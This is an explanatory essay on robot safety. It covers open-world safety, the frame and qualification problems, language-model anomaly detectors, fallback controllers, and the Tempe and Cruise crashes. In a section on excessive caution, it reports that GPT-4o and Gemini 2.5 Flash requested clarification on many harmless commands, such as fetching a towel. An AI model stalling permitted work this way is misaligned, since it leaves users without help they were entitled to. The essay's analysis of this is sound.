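Homes don't have the lanes and traffic rules that roads do. Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* that a household robot should meet its safety requirements even in situations it has never encountered, including when it cannot complete its task. They call this open-world safety and illustrate it with an imaginary robot named Tony.

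In one example, a user asks Tony to move a desk lamp whose cord runs through the handle of a glass pitcher near the edge of the table. Tony can move its arm without touching the pitcher and still drag it to the floor, so a check for collisions between the arm and the pitcher would miss the danger. Tony has to detect how the cord runs and needs the knowledge that a taut cord pulls on whatever it is wrapped around. If the handle hides the cord, Tony should look from another angle or ask the user.

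Sometimes a robot can no longer see the fact that matters most. The robot Tony wipes up spilled paint with a dark cloth, but another task interrupts Tony while it is rinsing the cloth. Later, someone asks Tony to wipe a light-coloured chair. The cloth is folded, so the camera cannot show whether there is still paint on it. A "cleaned" entry in Tony's records may mean only that Tony started cleaning the cloth. Tsai and colleagues would have Tony keep restricting the cloth's use until it has evidence that this particular cloth is clean.

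In the third example, Tony is carrying a container when a person steps into its path. Tony's usual abrupt stop works if the container is empty, but throws water at the person if it is full. A gentler stop avoids both hitting and splashing the person if it begins early enough. Tsai and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds, and the water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. When the controller took the liquid's motion into account, the stop took 0.87 seconds and the water tilted by only 5.3 degrees. A mobile robot moving at 1 m/s and slowing evenly over the same times would travel 37 cm in the faster stop and 44 cm in the gentler one. The robot can easily leave the extra 7 cm, but only if it has allowed for it before the person appears.

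These examples involve two different ways of losing protection. Tsai and colleagues call protection valid if the constraints in force are the right ones for the present situation and its history, and viable if the robot can still satisfy them. Let K be the set of commands that the constraints permit, and R the set of commands that the robot can still carry out. Then one can write

valid: K ⊆ S(x)

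viable: K ∩ R is not empty

With the lamp and the cloth, validity is at risk because the constraints permit a harmful command. With the full container, Tony may have the right constraint, "do not hit or splash the person", but no way left to obey it. The Tempe crash showed both failures, one after the other. For more than four seconds, the car's constraints permitted it to keep driving towards a pedestrian who was crossing the road. By the time the software predicted the collision, no braking command within Uber's limits could prevent it.

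The household scenarios are thought experiments, so they show what could go wrong but not how often it does. Some experiments cited by Tsai and colleagues are encouraging. One safety filter restricted an arm's movements differently depending on whether it held a dry sponge or a cup of water, and stopped it from putting a metal cup in a microwave. Another, called CORE, derived rules from camera images and enforced them on a four-legged robot. In 30 trials, the remaining failures all came from misreading the situation or drawing a boundary in the wrong place, not from failing to enforce a correct boundary. This suggests that validity, or setting the right boundary, is harder than enforcement.

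Benchmarks for physical safety have difficulty measuring whether a robot can find out the facts a safety rule depends on. SafeManip, for example, includes a rule that a robot must not touch a clean surface with a contaminated tool, but it uses a simulator to determine whether the tool is clean. A good score therefore shows that a robot obeys the rule when it has the facts, but in a real kitchen it would have to find them out itself. Tsai and colleagues propose tests in pairs. The request and the positions of the lamp and glass pitcher stay the same, and only the route of the cord changes, so that moving the lamp endangers the pitcher in one test but not in the other. A robot that ignores the cord fails the dangerous test. One that refuses every request involving glass keeps the pitcher safe both times, but fails to move the lamp when doing so would have been harmless.

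### Why nobody can write it all down

Designers could try to give Tony a complete list of conditions for moving a lamp. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, explained why such lists never end. To cross a river in a rowing boat, the boat must have oars, the oars must be unbroken, and they must fit the rowlocks. The boat must not leak. However long the list becomes, somebody can think of another condition. McCarthy called this the qualification problem. A rule of the form

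P₁ and P₂ and … and Pₙ → the action works

has no final n. For the lamp, the conditions include that nobody has screwed it to the table, that its cord does not run through a pitcher, and that the cat is not asleep on the cord.

McCarthy's own remedy was to replace the open end of the list with a single condition:

P₁ and nothing abnormal → the action works

The program treats a situation as normal until it has evidence otherwise, then withdraws its conclusion. People seem to do much the same, and a robot that had to rule out every abnormality first would never move a lamp. But somebody still has to specify what counts as evidence. A program will treat a cord through a handle as abnormal only if it connects cords with pulling. The assumption of normality is also wrong in the rare cases that cause accidents.

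Developers cannot anticipate everything a robot will encounter outside the laboratory. Marron, Limonad and colleagues (2020) note in *Expecting the Unexpected* that people will invent new objects after a robot's release, that customers will use it in places its developers never considered, and that developers leave out unlikely events to save time and money. Attackers will look for whatever the developers overlooked. Events can also combine in more ways than any team can test. Thirty conditions that can each be present or absent produce 2³⁰ combinations, which is more than a billion.

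Marron and colleagues suggest building in a few abstract rules, such as "when you cannot understand what is happening, slow down". Separate definitions specify which sensor data count as not understanding and what slowing down means for each machine. A car on a motorway would reduce its speed, while a delivery robot in a factory could stop at once. They also want robots to have general knowledge, for instance that people start moving on their own and boxes on the floor do not. The rule about slowing down fits the Tempe crash well, since an object whose classification changes several times within about a second is a plausible sign of not understanding. Whether a car could follow the rule in practice depends on how often its classification of harmless objects also changes this quickly, which cannot be determined from one crash.

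Actions cause a related difficulty with what stays the same. McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described it in 1969 as the frame problem. In formal logic, a program that contains the statement "moving the lamp changes the lamp's position" cannot conclude from it that the walls keep their colour. Someone has to add that as well. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts, a programmer might need up to 100,000 statements about what does not change. Logicians later found a compact form that needs only one statement per fact F:

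F holds afterwards if the action makes F true, or if F held before and the action does not make it false

This solves the bookkeeping but does not supply the list of actions that make F false. That list has to include indirect effects, such as a pitcher that stops being upright because a lamp has moved. The software also has to find the effects that matter before it is too late.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated this last point with a story in his 1984 essay *Cognitive Wheels*. A robot called R1 learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. It finds the battery on a wagon and pulls the wagon out of the room. R1 has in its memory that the bomb is on the same wagon, but it does not infer that the bomb will come along, and the explosion destroys it.

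Its designers build a successor, R1D1, which deduces the consequences of its actions, including side effects. R1D1 has proved that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and is working on a proof about how often the wheels will turn, when the bomb goes off. The designers conclude that a robot must distinguish relevant consequences from irrelevant ones. Their next model, R2D1, is still sitting outside the room when its bomb goes off, because it is working through thousands of irrelevant consequences and adding each one to a list of things to ignore.

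R1 had context awareness without common sense, much like a Tony that detects the cord and pulls anyway. R1D1 shows that correct reasoning is useless without priorities, because true consequences are endless and time is limited. R2D1's failure is the most instructive for engineers. Adding a relevance filter does not help if the filter has to examine every item to reject it. The robot somehow has to consider the bomb first, without reviewing the walls and wheels.

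### Asking a language model

Language models offer a possible way around this problem, because they learn from texts full of facts that people thought worth mentioning. A model given a description of a wagon carrying a battery and a bomb will probably mention the bomb before the colour of the walls, but its answer does not prove that it has considered everything relevant.

Elhafsi and colleagues applied the idea to vehicles in 2023. Software turned the camera image into a description, and a language model judged whether anything in it might cause the vehicle to behave unsafely. In 2024, Sinha and colleagues added a fast first test that compared the scene with earlier ones and passed only unusual scenes to the slower language model. Both teams looked for familiar objects in misleading arrangements, such as a truck carrying traffic lights. A detector that compares images with its training data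 may miss these, because trucks and traffic lights are both common.

*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (Loukas, Bassir and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on twelve real scenes that had caused automated vehicles to fail. The scenes included a vehicle with a picture of cyclists on its rear, flags that a vehicle's software had mistaken for traffic lights, and a police officer directing traffic by hand. An object detector searched each image for items from a list of phrases, and the items it found became the scene description. Four language models, instructed to reason step by step, each used this description to label the scene "normal" or "anomaly" and gave a confidence.

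The confidence that a scene was anomalous ranged from 5 to 95 per cent. If a vehicle acted only on values of at least 50 per cent, the models would have performed as follows:

| Model | Scenes flagged, out of 12 | Lowest confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 11 | 10% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 10 | 5% |
| Nemotron, 70 billion parameters | 9 | 6% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 8 | 5% |

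All four models agreed on only six scenes. Two models were more than 80 per cent confident about the police officer and the other two no more than 10 per cent, although all four received the same description. Only one model was confident about the picture of cyclists. These are open models from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

The design of the test is a more lasting problem. Loukas and colleagues wrote the detector's phrases with the twelve scenes in mind, and one phrase describes a traffic officer manually directing vehicles, so the language models often received a description that already named the anomaly. On the road, somebody would have to write such phrases before anyone had seen the scene, so the method would still need the endless list that the language model was supposed to replace. The test also contained no ordinary scenes, so the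 false-alarm rate is unknown, and a program that always answered "anomaly" would have scored twelve out of twelve. Loukas and colleagues did not measure the delay either.

Salvi and Hu (2026), in *Fail-RAG*, accept that a list is necessary and make it easy to extend. Their system watches robots in warehouse tasks, such as stacking boxes on a pallet. It works as follows:

1. Software combines several video frames into one image that shows the course of the movement.
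2. An encoder turns this image into a vector u of 512 numbers.
3. The software compares u with the vectors w of stored examples, each of which has a description of what went wrong or a note that all was normal. The distance is 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two vectors.
4. A vision-language model receives the new image and the closest examples. For each part of the operation, such as the arm or the pallet, it answers "normal", "anomalous" or "unknown" and gives a reason.

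If each vector had only two numbers, the new image might have the vector (0.6, 0.8). A stored image of a gripper losing suction might have (0.8, 0.6), and one of an upside-down box (0, 1). The cosines are 0.96 and 0.80, so the distances are 0.04 and 0.20, and the model receives the gripper example first.

Across five tasks, the stored examples raised the model's accuracy by about 25 percentage points on average. The gain was larger on real robots than in simulation, possibly because shadows and lighting cause errors when the model has no examples from the same place. Engineers can add a new failure by storing a few images, without retraining. But Salvi and Hu tested the system only on the kinds of failure they had stored, with three test images for every five stored, so the result does not show how it handles new kinds. The system did worst on a mobile robot carrying a stack of goods that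 may topple when the robot speeds up or brakes. It often retrieved the wrong examples for this task, and in one case the stored examples brought no improvement. The task resembles Tony's full container, where safety depends on how the load will react.

Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) write in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* that language models used as judges are generally slow and sensitive to the wording of the prompt, and that they sometimes invent things. Their slowness rules out many uses. Fail-RAG sampled one frame every 0.4 to 20 seconds, depending on the task, and the model's computing time adds to the delay. The vision-language model that Park and colleagues tested as a failure detector needed 2.3 seconds per judgement.

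At Tempe, a model that relied on the camera and took 2.3 seconds to answer would have finished after the collision, because the woman becomes visible in the forward camera's recording only about two seconds before impact. A model given a lidar-based description could have started 5.2 seconds before impact and finished with 2.9 seconds left. The car would then have been about 55 m away, and it needed 42 m to stop, which leaves a margin of about 0.6 seconds. That margin assumes that the model's first answer was right and that the description did not call her a stationary unknown object, which is how the car's software classified her 5.2 seconds before impact.

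Designers can have a slow model interpret the scene in advance and a fast controller react to hazards. Tsai and colleagues see this as promising but warn that the controller needs the relevant context before a hazard appears. For example, the slow model could determine that Tony's container is full while Tony is still in the kitchen, and the controller could then keep a longer stopping distance all the way down the hall.

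### "The robot should have known"

After an accident, people often say that the robot should have known. The claim has three premises:

1. The decisive fact was available to the robot's sensors.
2. The software could have recognised in time that the fact mattered.
3. The system could have acted on it.

All three must be true. If the robot lacked the fact, it needed another sensor. If the software could not recognise its importance in time, it needed better knowledge or more speed. If it could not act, the remedy lies in its brakes, its limits or its back-up modes. Known accidents differ in where the claim fails:

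| Accident | Fact available | Importance recognisable in time | Action possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | Yes, for 5.6 seconds | Yes, with better path prediction | Yes, until about two seconds before impact |
| Mars Polar Lander | Yes, the leg sensors read "off" again | Yes, within about a minute | Yes, by clearing the stored flag |
| Schiaparelli | Yes, from the radar | Probably | Perhaps, with back-up modes |
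| Tu-204 | In part, from one of two switches | Doubtful | Yes, by extending the spoilers |
| Robot cell, 2018 | Apparently not | No, without the fact | Yes, by not starting the cycle |

The claim holds most clearly for the Mars Polar Lander, if the review board is right about the cause. It holds almost as clearly for HAKUTO-R Mission 1, because the rangefinder supplied the true altitude and the software needed only a terrain map to interpret it.

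For the Tu-204, the second premise is in doubt. A signal from the left leg alone may mean that the aircraft is rolling with too little load on the right, or that one wheel has touched briefly and the aircraft is about to lift off again. Distinguishing these cases would have required other evidence, such as how long the signal had lasted. In the robot cell, the first premise fails, because the description of the accident mentions no sensor that detected the worker.

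The Tempe crash is less simple than the table suggests, because the answer to the third premise changes over time. Five seconds before the impact, the car could have slowed down gently. At 1.2 seconds, Uber's software could no longer stop the car within its limits, but the car itself was still capable of much more. It had Volvo's automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. When Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash, its system started braking 1.4 seconds before the impact, avoided hitting the woman in 17 of them, and reduced the speed to less than 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally, so the system might have avoided fewer collisions in reality. But the NTSB also cites a British closed-track test with a dummy pushing a bicycle, in which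 the same car model either stopped in time or slowed down considerably.

### Would one written check have been enough?

A sceptical engineer could reply that none of these machines needed common sense. One more line of code in the Mars Polar Lander's software would have reset the flag. Schiaparelli needed a check for negative altitudes, and Uber's car needed to keep an object's past positions when it reclassified the object. Such checks are fast, need little computation and are testable, whereas a language model that is 85 per cent sure of its answer has none of these advantages.

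The usual explanation for a missing check is that nobody knew which one to write. Before the accident, the right check was one of countless possible checks, and a robot programmed with all of them would constantly stop for false alarms. Designers take that problem seriously, as the one-second pause in Uber's software shows. The explanation is convincing for the lamp and the pitcher, because hardly anyone would think to write a check for cords that run through handles.

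People at Uber knew before the Tempe crash that pedestrians occasionally crossed in the middle of a block. Uber's test vehicles had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators had reported these crossings, and the company's training prepared operators for them. At the site, a brick pattern on the median looked like a footpath, although signs directed pedestrians to the crosswalk. The NTSB considers mid-block crossings a risk that anyone testing in a city should anticipate. Uber relied on the operator to deal with them, while its software assigned pedestrians a goal only near crosswalks. Information about the hazard was available in other cases too. JPL's fault tree for the Mars Polar Lander included a premature touchdown signal, and Schiaparelli's designers had simulations with rotation rates not far below the gyroscope's limit.

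Warnings found after a crash can be misleading, because investigators search for them and usually find some. The same engineers may have had hundreds of equally plausible warnings about things that never happened, and accident reports seldom count those. But the reports do show that someone in the organisation often knew about the problem, even when the programmer who wrote the code did not.

Written checks can also express common sense, so the choice between the two is less stark than the objection assumes. One such check is "An object keeps its position and speed when its class changes." It would have helped in Tempe, and it would also help with a cyclist who dismounts or a dog that the software takes for a plastic bag. Engineers could write it without foreseeing a woman pushing a bicycle at night. General checks like this cover far more situations than a rule about one hazard, and engineers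 can look for them systematically while designing the robot. A language model can help at that stage, because a delay of several seconds does not matter and an engineer can discard its bad suggestions. Tsai and colleagues mention ASIMOV, a project that explores how to generate and judge such rules. A rule for Tony might be that whatever is attached to an object moves when the object does. Engineers can write that rule today, but to apply it Tony would still have to detect that the cord runs through the handle.

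## What a robot should do when a check fails

Suppose Tony, the imaginary household robot, detects that the lamp's cord runs through the handle of the pitcher. This protects the pitcher only if Tony then does something other than pull. In *Physical AI*, a survey of robots that learn, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) likewise point out that monitors in general prevent harm only if the system can still intervene after detecting a problem.

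The response has to satisfy two conditions. It has to be safe in the actual state x, which is hard to ensure because the check has just cast doubt on the estimate x̂. It also has to take effect in time:

time to detect + time to switch + time the response needs < time until harm

Designers can work through both conditions before the robot goes into service. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for deploying robots, recommends that they specify, for every monitored condition, the signal that measures it, the threshold for a violation, the robot's required response, and the deadline for that response.

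### Cutting power, stopping under control and slowing down

A safe state is a condition in which a machine can remain without unacceptable risk. Standing still is often a safe state. Gao and colleagues summarise the three stop categories in IEC 60204-1, an international standard for machinery. A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors at once, so friction, brakes and gravity determine how the machine comes to rest. A category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts the power. A category 2 stop is also controlled but leaves the power on, so the motors can hold their position.

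The machine can also continue in a reduced mode, for example at a lower speed, in a smaller area, or without the skills that depend on a suspect sensor. Which response is safe depends on the machine:

| Response | Fenced arm | Car in traffic | Balancing humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the power | Usually safe, but the arm may drop its load | Dangerous at speed, because the car coasts | Falls over |
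| Stop under control | Safe, if the arm has room to brake | Safe on a quiet street, dangerous on a motorway | Safe with both feet down, but freezing in mid-stride causes a fall |
| Reduced mode | Safe while nobody is inside the fence | Often the best way out of a lane, if the car's picture of its surroundings is right | Possible while its sense of balance still works |

If an H1 lost power, a bystander would have only about a second to step away before it hit the floor. A rigid pole of the robot's height, about 1.8 m, takes about 1.2 seconds to fall from a six-degree lean, and its top hits the floor at about 7 m/s. A limp robot would fold at the knees instead, but it would still fall in about a second.

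On REK's crane, by contrast, cutting the power would probably have been the best response, because the rope held the robot up and limp limbs soon stop swinging. The right response to a failed ground-contact check therefore depends on whether the robot is standing on the ground, which is what's in doubt. If the check fails because the robot is leaning on a table, cutting the power makes it fall. Bending the knees slowly with limited torque might work in both cases. A robot that can still balance would sink into a crouch, and one on a crane would only draw up its legs.

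### How early the alarm has to come

A wheeled robot is simpler, because braking almost always helps. Suppose it travels at 1.5 m/s, takes 0.1 seconds to react to an alarm, and brakes at 2 m/s². It needs

d = v × t + v² / 2a = 1.5 × 0.1 + 1.5² / (2 × 2) ≈ 0.71 m

to stop. The alarm has to come while at least that much distance remains. If the robot's sensors first register an obstacle 1 m ahead, the check has the other 0.29 m to work with, or 0.19 seconds. A residual test that waits for three failures in a row at 50 readings a second reports a large fault after 0.14 seconds on average, which is usually early enough. For the smaller fault in the earlier example it needs 1.2 seconds, and by then the robot has hit the obstacle.

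Slowing down is especially effective because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. At 0.75 m/s the robot stops within 0.22 m, which leaves just over a second for the check. The main argument for a reduced mode is that it gives every later check more time.

The calculation is programmed to assume a dry floor and a stationary obstacle. If a wet floor limits braking to 1 m/s², the robot needs 1.28 m to stop. On a dry floor it stops in 0.85 seconds, but a person walking towards it at 1.5 m/s covers 1.28 m in that time, so the alarm has to come when they are still 2 m apart.

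### The Cruise accident of 2 October 2023

A driverless taxi in San Francisco stopped within two seconds of hitting a woman, then drove on with her underneath because its software had selected a manoeuvre meant to reach a safer place. The taxi's operator, Cruise, hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines Exponent's partly redacted findings with those of a law firm that Cruise also hired.

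At 9:29 p.m. the empty car and a human-driven Nissan beside it set off after their traffic light turned green. The woman entered the crosswalk on the far side against her signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at 35 km/h and threw her into the path of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled.

Cruise's software had been tracking the woman and the Nissan on paths that led to a collision, but it did not account for the possibility that two other road users might collide. It lost track of the woman after the Nissan hit her and then recognised her only intermittently. Shortly before the impact, it detected occupied space ahead and, as programmed, treated it as a possible person. Exponent found that the car would have avoided hitting her if it had braked when she entered the lane, 0.78 seconds before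 the impact. The software sent the braking command about half a second after she entered the lane, and the car hit her at 30 km/h.

| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The front bumper hits the woman, and the software classifies the collision as a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | The car sets off to pull over, with the woman beneath it |
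| 3.8 | The left front wheel spins because her body resists the movement |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect and find the car already pulling over |
| 5.8 | The software responds to the wheel slip by slowing the car gradually |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 12 km/h |

Cruise explains in a recall document published by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, that it had programmed the car to either pull over or stay put after a collision, depending on who was involved, where the impact was, and how severe it seemed. To locate the impact, the software relied on where it had last tracked the woman. But according to Koopman, she was so close to the car that its body largely hid her from the lidar. The software therefore got the type of impact wrong, and the car pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. Cruise says Exponent also found a mapping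 error, in which the software did not recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane and looked for a lane further out. Exponent considered this a contributing factor and the wrong impact type the leading cause.

Exponent identified no hardware or software failure, so the accident fits the definition of a false picture. The software estimated that something had struck the car from the side and that the car was still blocking an inner lane. In fact, a person was under the car and there was no lane to pull over to. The manoeuvre was meant to reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition. Koopman points out that the term is weaker than it sounds, since it means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. The car had already made such a stop at 1.78 seconds.

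Pulling over could have been dangerous even if the classification had been right, because a pedestrian struck by the side of a car may also end up partly beneath it. In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), Koopman criticises the decision to let a car move by itself after any impact that might involve a pedestrian. The software also had evidence against moving. It had braked for a presumed person two seconds earlier, and a side camera showed the woman's legs throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but didn't classify or track them.

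A second wrong diagnosis limited the harm. Cruise had programmed the car to move up to 100 feet (30 m) while pulling over. According to Luu's notes on the law firm's report, it stopped after 20 feet because the wheels were turning at different speeds, which the software wrongly attributed to a failed wheel-speed sensor. Slowing to a stop was right whether the sensor had failed or something was obstructing the wheel, whereas pulling over was acceptable, at best, only if the software's first diagnosis was correct.

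On 7 November 2023, Cruise filed a recall of the software in 950 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the company's own assessment was that with the update, the car "would have remained stationary" on 2 October. NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, after Cruise had ceased operations.

### Handing over to a simpler controller

Cruise's car began its fallback, a pullover, from a state in which pulling over was unsafe. The Simplex design requires engineers to determine beforehand which states a fallback works from. It combines an advanced controller, often learned and too complicated to verify, with a simple one whose behavior engineers have verified. A monitor normally lets the advanced controller command the motors and switches to the simple one when necessary.

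The monitor has to switch to the simple controller while the machine is still in the recoverable region, the set of states from which that controller can keep the machine safe. It therefore has to switch if the machine could leave the region before the next check.

The wheeled robot's simple controller brakes. Suppose the robot is approaching a wall at 1.5 m/s and the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds. The robot travels 0.15 m between checks and needs 0.71 m to stop, so the advanced controller may stay in charge only if the wall is at least 0.86 m away at each check. At 0.90 m, the monitor leaves it in charge. At the next check the wall is 0.75 m away, so the monitor switches to the simple controller, and the robot stops about 4 cm from the wall. If the advanced controller could accelerate at 1 m/s² between checks, the limit would rise to about 0.96 m, and the monitor would have to switch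 at 0.90 m.

Gao and colleagues add that designers need a rule for handing control back. Without one, the two controllers might alternate rapidly near the limit. The monitor could, for instance, wait until the robot has 1.2 m of free space before returning control.

A recoverable region is much harder to calculate for a humanoid. Gao and colleagues mention a verified switching rule for an inverted pendulum, a pole that a motor keeps upright, but the proof holds only for that model. Methods that calculate the region on a grid soon become unmanageable. With ten values for each of the 29 joint angles of Unitree's G1, the grid would have 10²⁹ points, even without including speeds. Munn and colleagues note that equations for a humanoid's movements are often incomplete, or so conservative that they rule out agile movement.

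Engineers can instead let the software learn when to switch. In Recovery RL, one learned policy performs the task and another takes over when the predicted risk becomes high. In six simulated settings and an obstacle-avoidance task on a real robot, it balanced safety and success better than the methods it was compared with. But a learned fallback gives up the point of Simplex, which was to rely on a simple controller that engineers had verified.

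Simplex also does not protect against a false estimate that the monitor and both controllers use. If the robot's rangefinder overestimates the distance to a wall by 0.5 m, the monitor switches to the verified controller 0.5 m too late, and the robot hits the wall while braking.

### Controlled falls, contracts and language models

A planned fall may be the least harmful option for a robot that cannot stop safely. RAPT, the anomaly detector for humanoids, triggers predefined responses that include a safe stop, a recovery movement and a controlled fall. A robot can soften the impact by lowering itself in the second before it hits the floor. If the H1's motors lower its centre of mass from 0.9 m to 0.5 m in that time, they absorb about 180 of the 415 joules that the fall would otherwise release.

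RAPT has to trigger its response before anyone knows what caused the fault, because the language model diagnoses the fault only afterwards. Munn and colleagues' results do not show how often a controlled fall protected the robot, or whether the robot could fall away from a person.

A different kind of response applies to robots that a language model directs. Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, published in April, describe a system called SafeGate. It first decides whether to authorise a command, reject it or ask the user for more information. For each authorised task it then compiles a task safety contract with three kinds of condition. For a command such as "bring the hot coffee to my daughter", a contract might contain:

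- an invariant, which must hold throughout: the cup is upright
- a guard, which must hold before a particular action: the daughter is sitting down before the robot hands her the cup
- an abort condition, which must never become true: a small child is within reach of the cup

Software checks the planned actions against the contract before the robot moves. While the robot works, a monitor checks guards before each action, invariants after it, and abort conditions both times. Any violation halts the task, and the monitor then rejects every further action. The planner cannot override the monitor, even if it generates a plausible reason to continue.

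The monitor has an advantage over a warning, which the language model can override, but it checks only once per action. If carrying the cup down the hall counts as one action and takes ten seconds, a child who runs up after two seconds may go unnoticed for another eight. The monitor's only response to a violation is to halt, which leaves the robot holding the hot coffee next to the child. On a humanoid, the halt must stop the plan but leave the balance controller running. Obi and colleagues report only qualitative results for the monitor on a real robot. Their benchmark figures cover the decision made before the task starts.

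A language model could also choose the fallback. It might have a robot carrying a hot pan put the pan down before stopping, a step that a fixed rule could easily omit. But a robot moving at 1.5 m/s would travel almost 3.5 m in the 2.3 seconds that the model in the earlier examples needed to answer. The robot therefore needs an automatic first response, such as slowing down, that leaves the other fallbacks possible. The model can then choose from a short list of fallbacks that engineers have tested, and the robot stops if no answer arrives by the deadline.

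KnowNo, a method for planners that use language models, could help to limit bad choices. The model scores the possible actions, and the software keeps those above a threshold. The software sets this threshold using earlier examples, so that the right action is among those kept in, say, 85 per cent of cases. The robot carries out the action if only one remains and asks a person if several do. For example, if the model gives "put the pan on the counter" a score of 0.55, "stand still" 0.30 and "go back to the stove" 0.10, a threshold of 0.2 leaves two actions, so the robot has to ask.

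Gao and colleagues stress that this guarantee does not certify physical safety. Like Hide-and-Seek's limit on false alarms, it also stops holding once the robot leaves familiar conditions.

### Halting at any doubt

Stopping whenever anything is uncertain is usually right for a fenced-off robot arm, but a car that stops in its lane may cause a collision behind it or delay an ambulance. San Francisco's emergency services had filed dozens of complaints about robotaxis that blocked roads or disrupted their work. Koopman suspects that such criticism led Cruise to make its cars pull over immediately, though Exponent's redacted report does not give this reason.

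An example shows how the best response depends on the probability p that an alarm is real. Suppose that an accident would cost 100 units, and that stopping prevents it but costs 10 because of the danger from behind. Driving slowly costs 2 and reduces the damage of an accident from 100 to 25. The expected costs are

continue: 100p

slow down: 2 + 25p

stop: 10

If one alarm in eight is real, the expected loss is 12.5 for continuing, 10 for stopping and about 5 for slowing down. Slowing down has the lowest expected loss unless the probability that an alarm is real is below about 3 per cent, when continuing is better, or above 32 per cent, when stopping is better.

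Such a calculation is weak because it treats the consequences of each response as known. Cruise's designers presumably considered a pullover low-risk, and it would have been if nobody had been under the car. This is a reason to require stronger evidence for leaving a safe state than for entering one. A car that stops unnecessarily can drive on a minute later. Cruise's car set off again after a twentieth of a second, which left no time to gather evidence about the impact.

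Too much caution can also make a robot useless. Obi and colleagues gave SafeGate and two older language models 83 safe commands. SafeGate authorised 93 per cent of them. GPT-4o asked for more information on 48 per cent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 80 per cent, including for harmless requests such as fetching a towel from a shelf. All three blocked every unsafe command. But when a command was ambiguous and the right response was to ask, SafeGate asked in only 28 per cent of cases, compared with 91 per cent for GPT-4o. The team also wrote the benchmark, so SafeGate's figures may be lower on commands from real users.

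### When a remote human can help

A person can often settle a doubt that software cannot, but only if the robot has a safe way to wait. An H1 that starts to fall has about a second, too little time for anyone to open a video link. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* therefore leaves balance, contact and collisions to automatic protection. It gives people the decisions that allow more time, such as what an ambiguous instruction means or whether a robot may resume work.

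The Cruise car could have waited safely once it had stopped. It requested help from the remote staff in Arizona but moved off without waiting for an answer. They connected within five seconds of the impact, about three seconds after the car had first stopped. One of them later described seeing the woman flung onto the bonnet and hearing the bumps. Those observations would have been enough reason to keep the car where it was, even though nobody could yet tell exactly where she lay. Blocking the lane for a minute would have been a minor inconvenience after a collision with a pedestrian.

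The remote staff would have had to make that decision with little information. The first video they received lasted three seconds and showed only the collision. Cruise's incident team initially classified the accident as minor and corrected this two hours later. By most accounts, Cruise employees did not learn of the dragging until the next morning. People need good evidence to make good decisions, so *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* calls for a handover that includes the robot's state, the hazard, the available actions and the time left to respond.

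Robots make better use of people's attention when they ask for help selectively. ThriftyDAgger, a method Gao and colleagues describe, calls for help when a situation is unfamiliar or the task seems likely to fail, and adjusts its thresholds to the time a supervisor can spare. Ten participants played a memory game while supervising simulated robots that inserted pegs. Both the robots and the participants did better with ThriftyDAgger than with the next-best methods. But the method measures risk as the chance of failing the task, so it might not call for help when a robot is about to injure someone while completing the task.

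One supervisor can look after many robots only if their problems occur at different times. If 20 robots together raise an alarm every 44 minutes, as in the earlier example, a supervisor who needs two minutes per alarm is busy less than 5 per cent of the time. If a change in the lighting stops all 20 at once, the last one waits 38 minutes before the supervisor gets to it. If the network fails, no robot gets an answer, and each must stay in its waiting state until the connection returns or someone arrives in person.

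## Safeguards that do not depend on the robot's judgement

A technician who approaches a stopped robot comes within its reach, and should not have to trust software that has just had a problem. Safety engineers therefore rely on fences, force limits, emergency stops and other safeguards that work even when the robot's state estimate is wrong.

### Remove, guard, warn

The European Union's 2023 Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to apply its safety principles "in the order given", according to the text reprinted on the compliance website Certifico. They must first eliminate a hazard through the machine's design, or at least reduce the risk. Then they must fit guards or protective devices against any remaining risk. Warnings, training and protective equipment come last.

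The order of preference for safeguards reflects how much has to go right at the moment of danger. If an arm only stacks light boxes, its designers can choose motors too weak to injure anyone, so nothing has to go right at that moment. If the boxes are heavy, the arm needs strong motors and a fence, and the fence has to be closed. A warning sign works only if people read it, believe it and still remember it when they are busy.

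This order has no separate step for the robot's own judgement. Software that protects people counts as a protective device, so it must be as dependable as any other protective device. This is hard to achieve because the robot's sensors must detect the person, its estimate of the person's position must be correct, and its policy must choose a harmless movement in time.

Let L be the set of movements that the hardware can produce. If

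L ⊆ S(x) for every state x that can occur

then every possible command is safe, and a false estimate does no harm. Weak motors achieve this by making L smaller. A fence leaves L as it is and rules out the states in which a person is within reach.

### What each safeguard depends on

Most safeguards need very little information about the situation, but each has programmed assumptions of its own:

| Safeguard | What it has to detect | What its designers assume |
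|---|---|---|
| Fence | Nothing | Nobody climbs over it, and the robot cannot reach or throw anything past it |
| Interlocked door, which stops the robot when opened | Whether the door is closed | A closed door means an empty cell |
| Presence sensor, such as a light curtain or laser scanner | Whether something is in a zone | The zone covers every place where a person could be, and nobody approaches too fast |
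| Force and speed limits | The robot's own torques and speeds | Contact below the limits is harmless, whatever the robot is holding |
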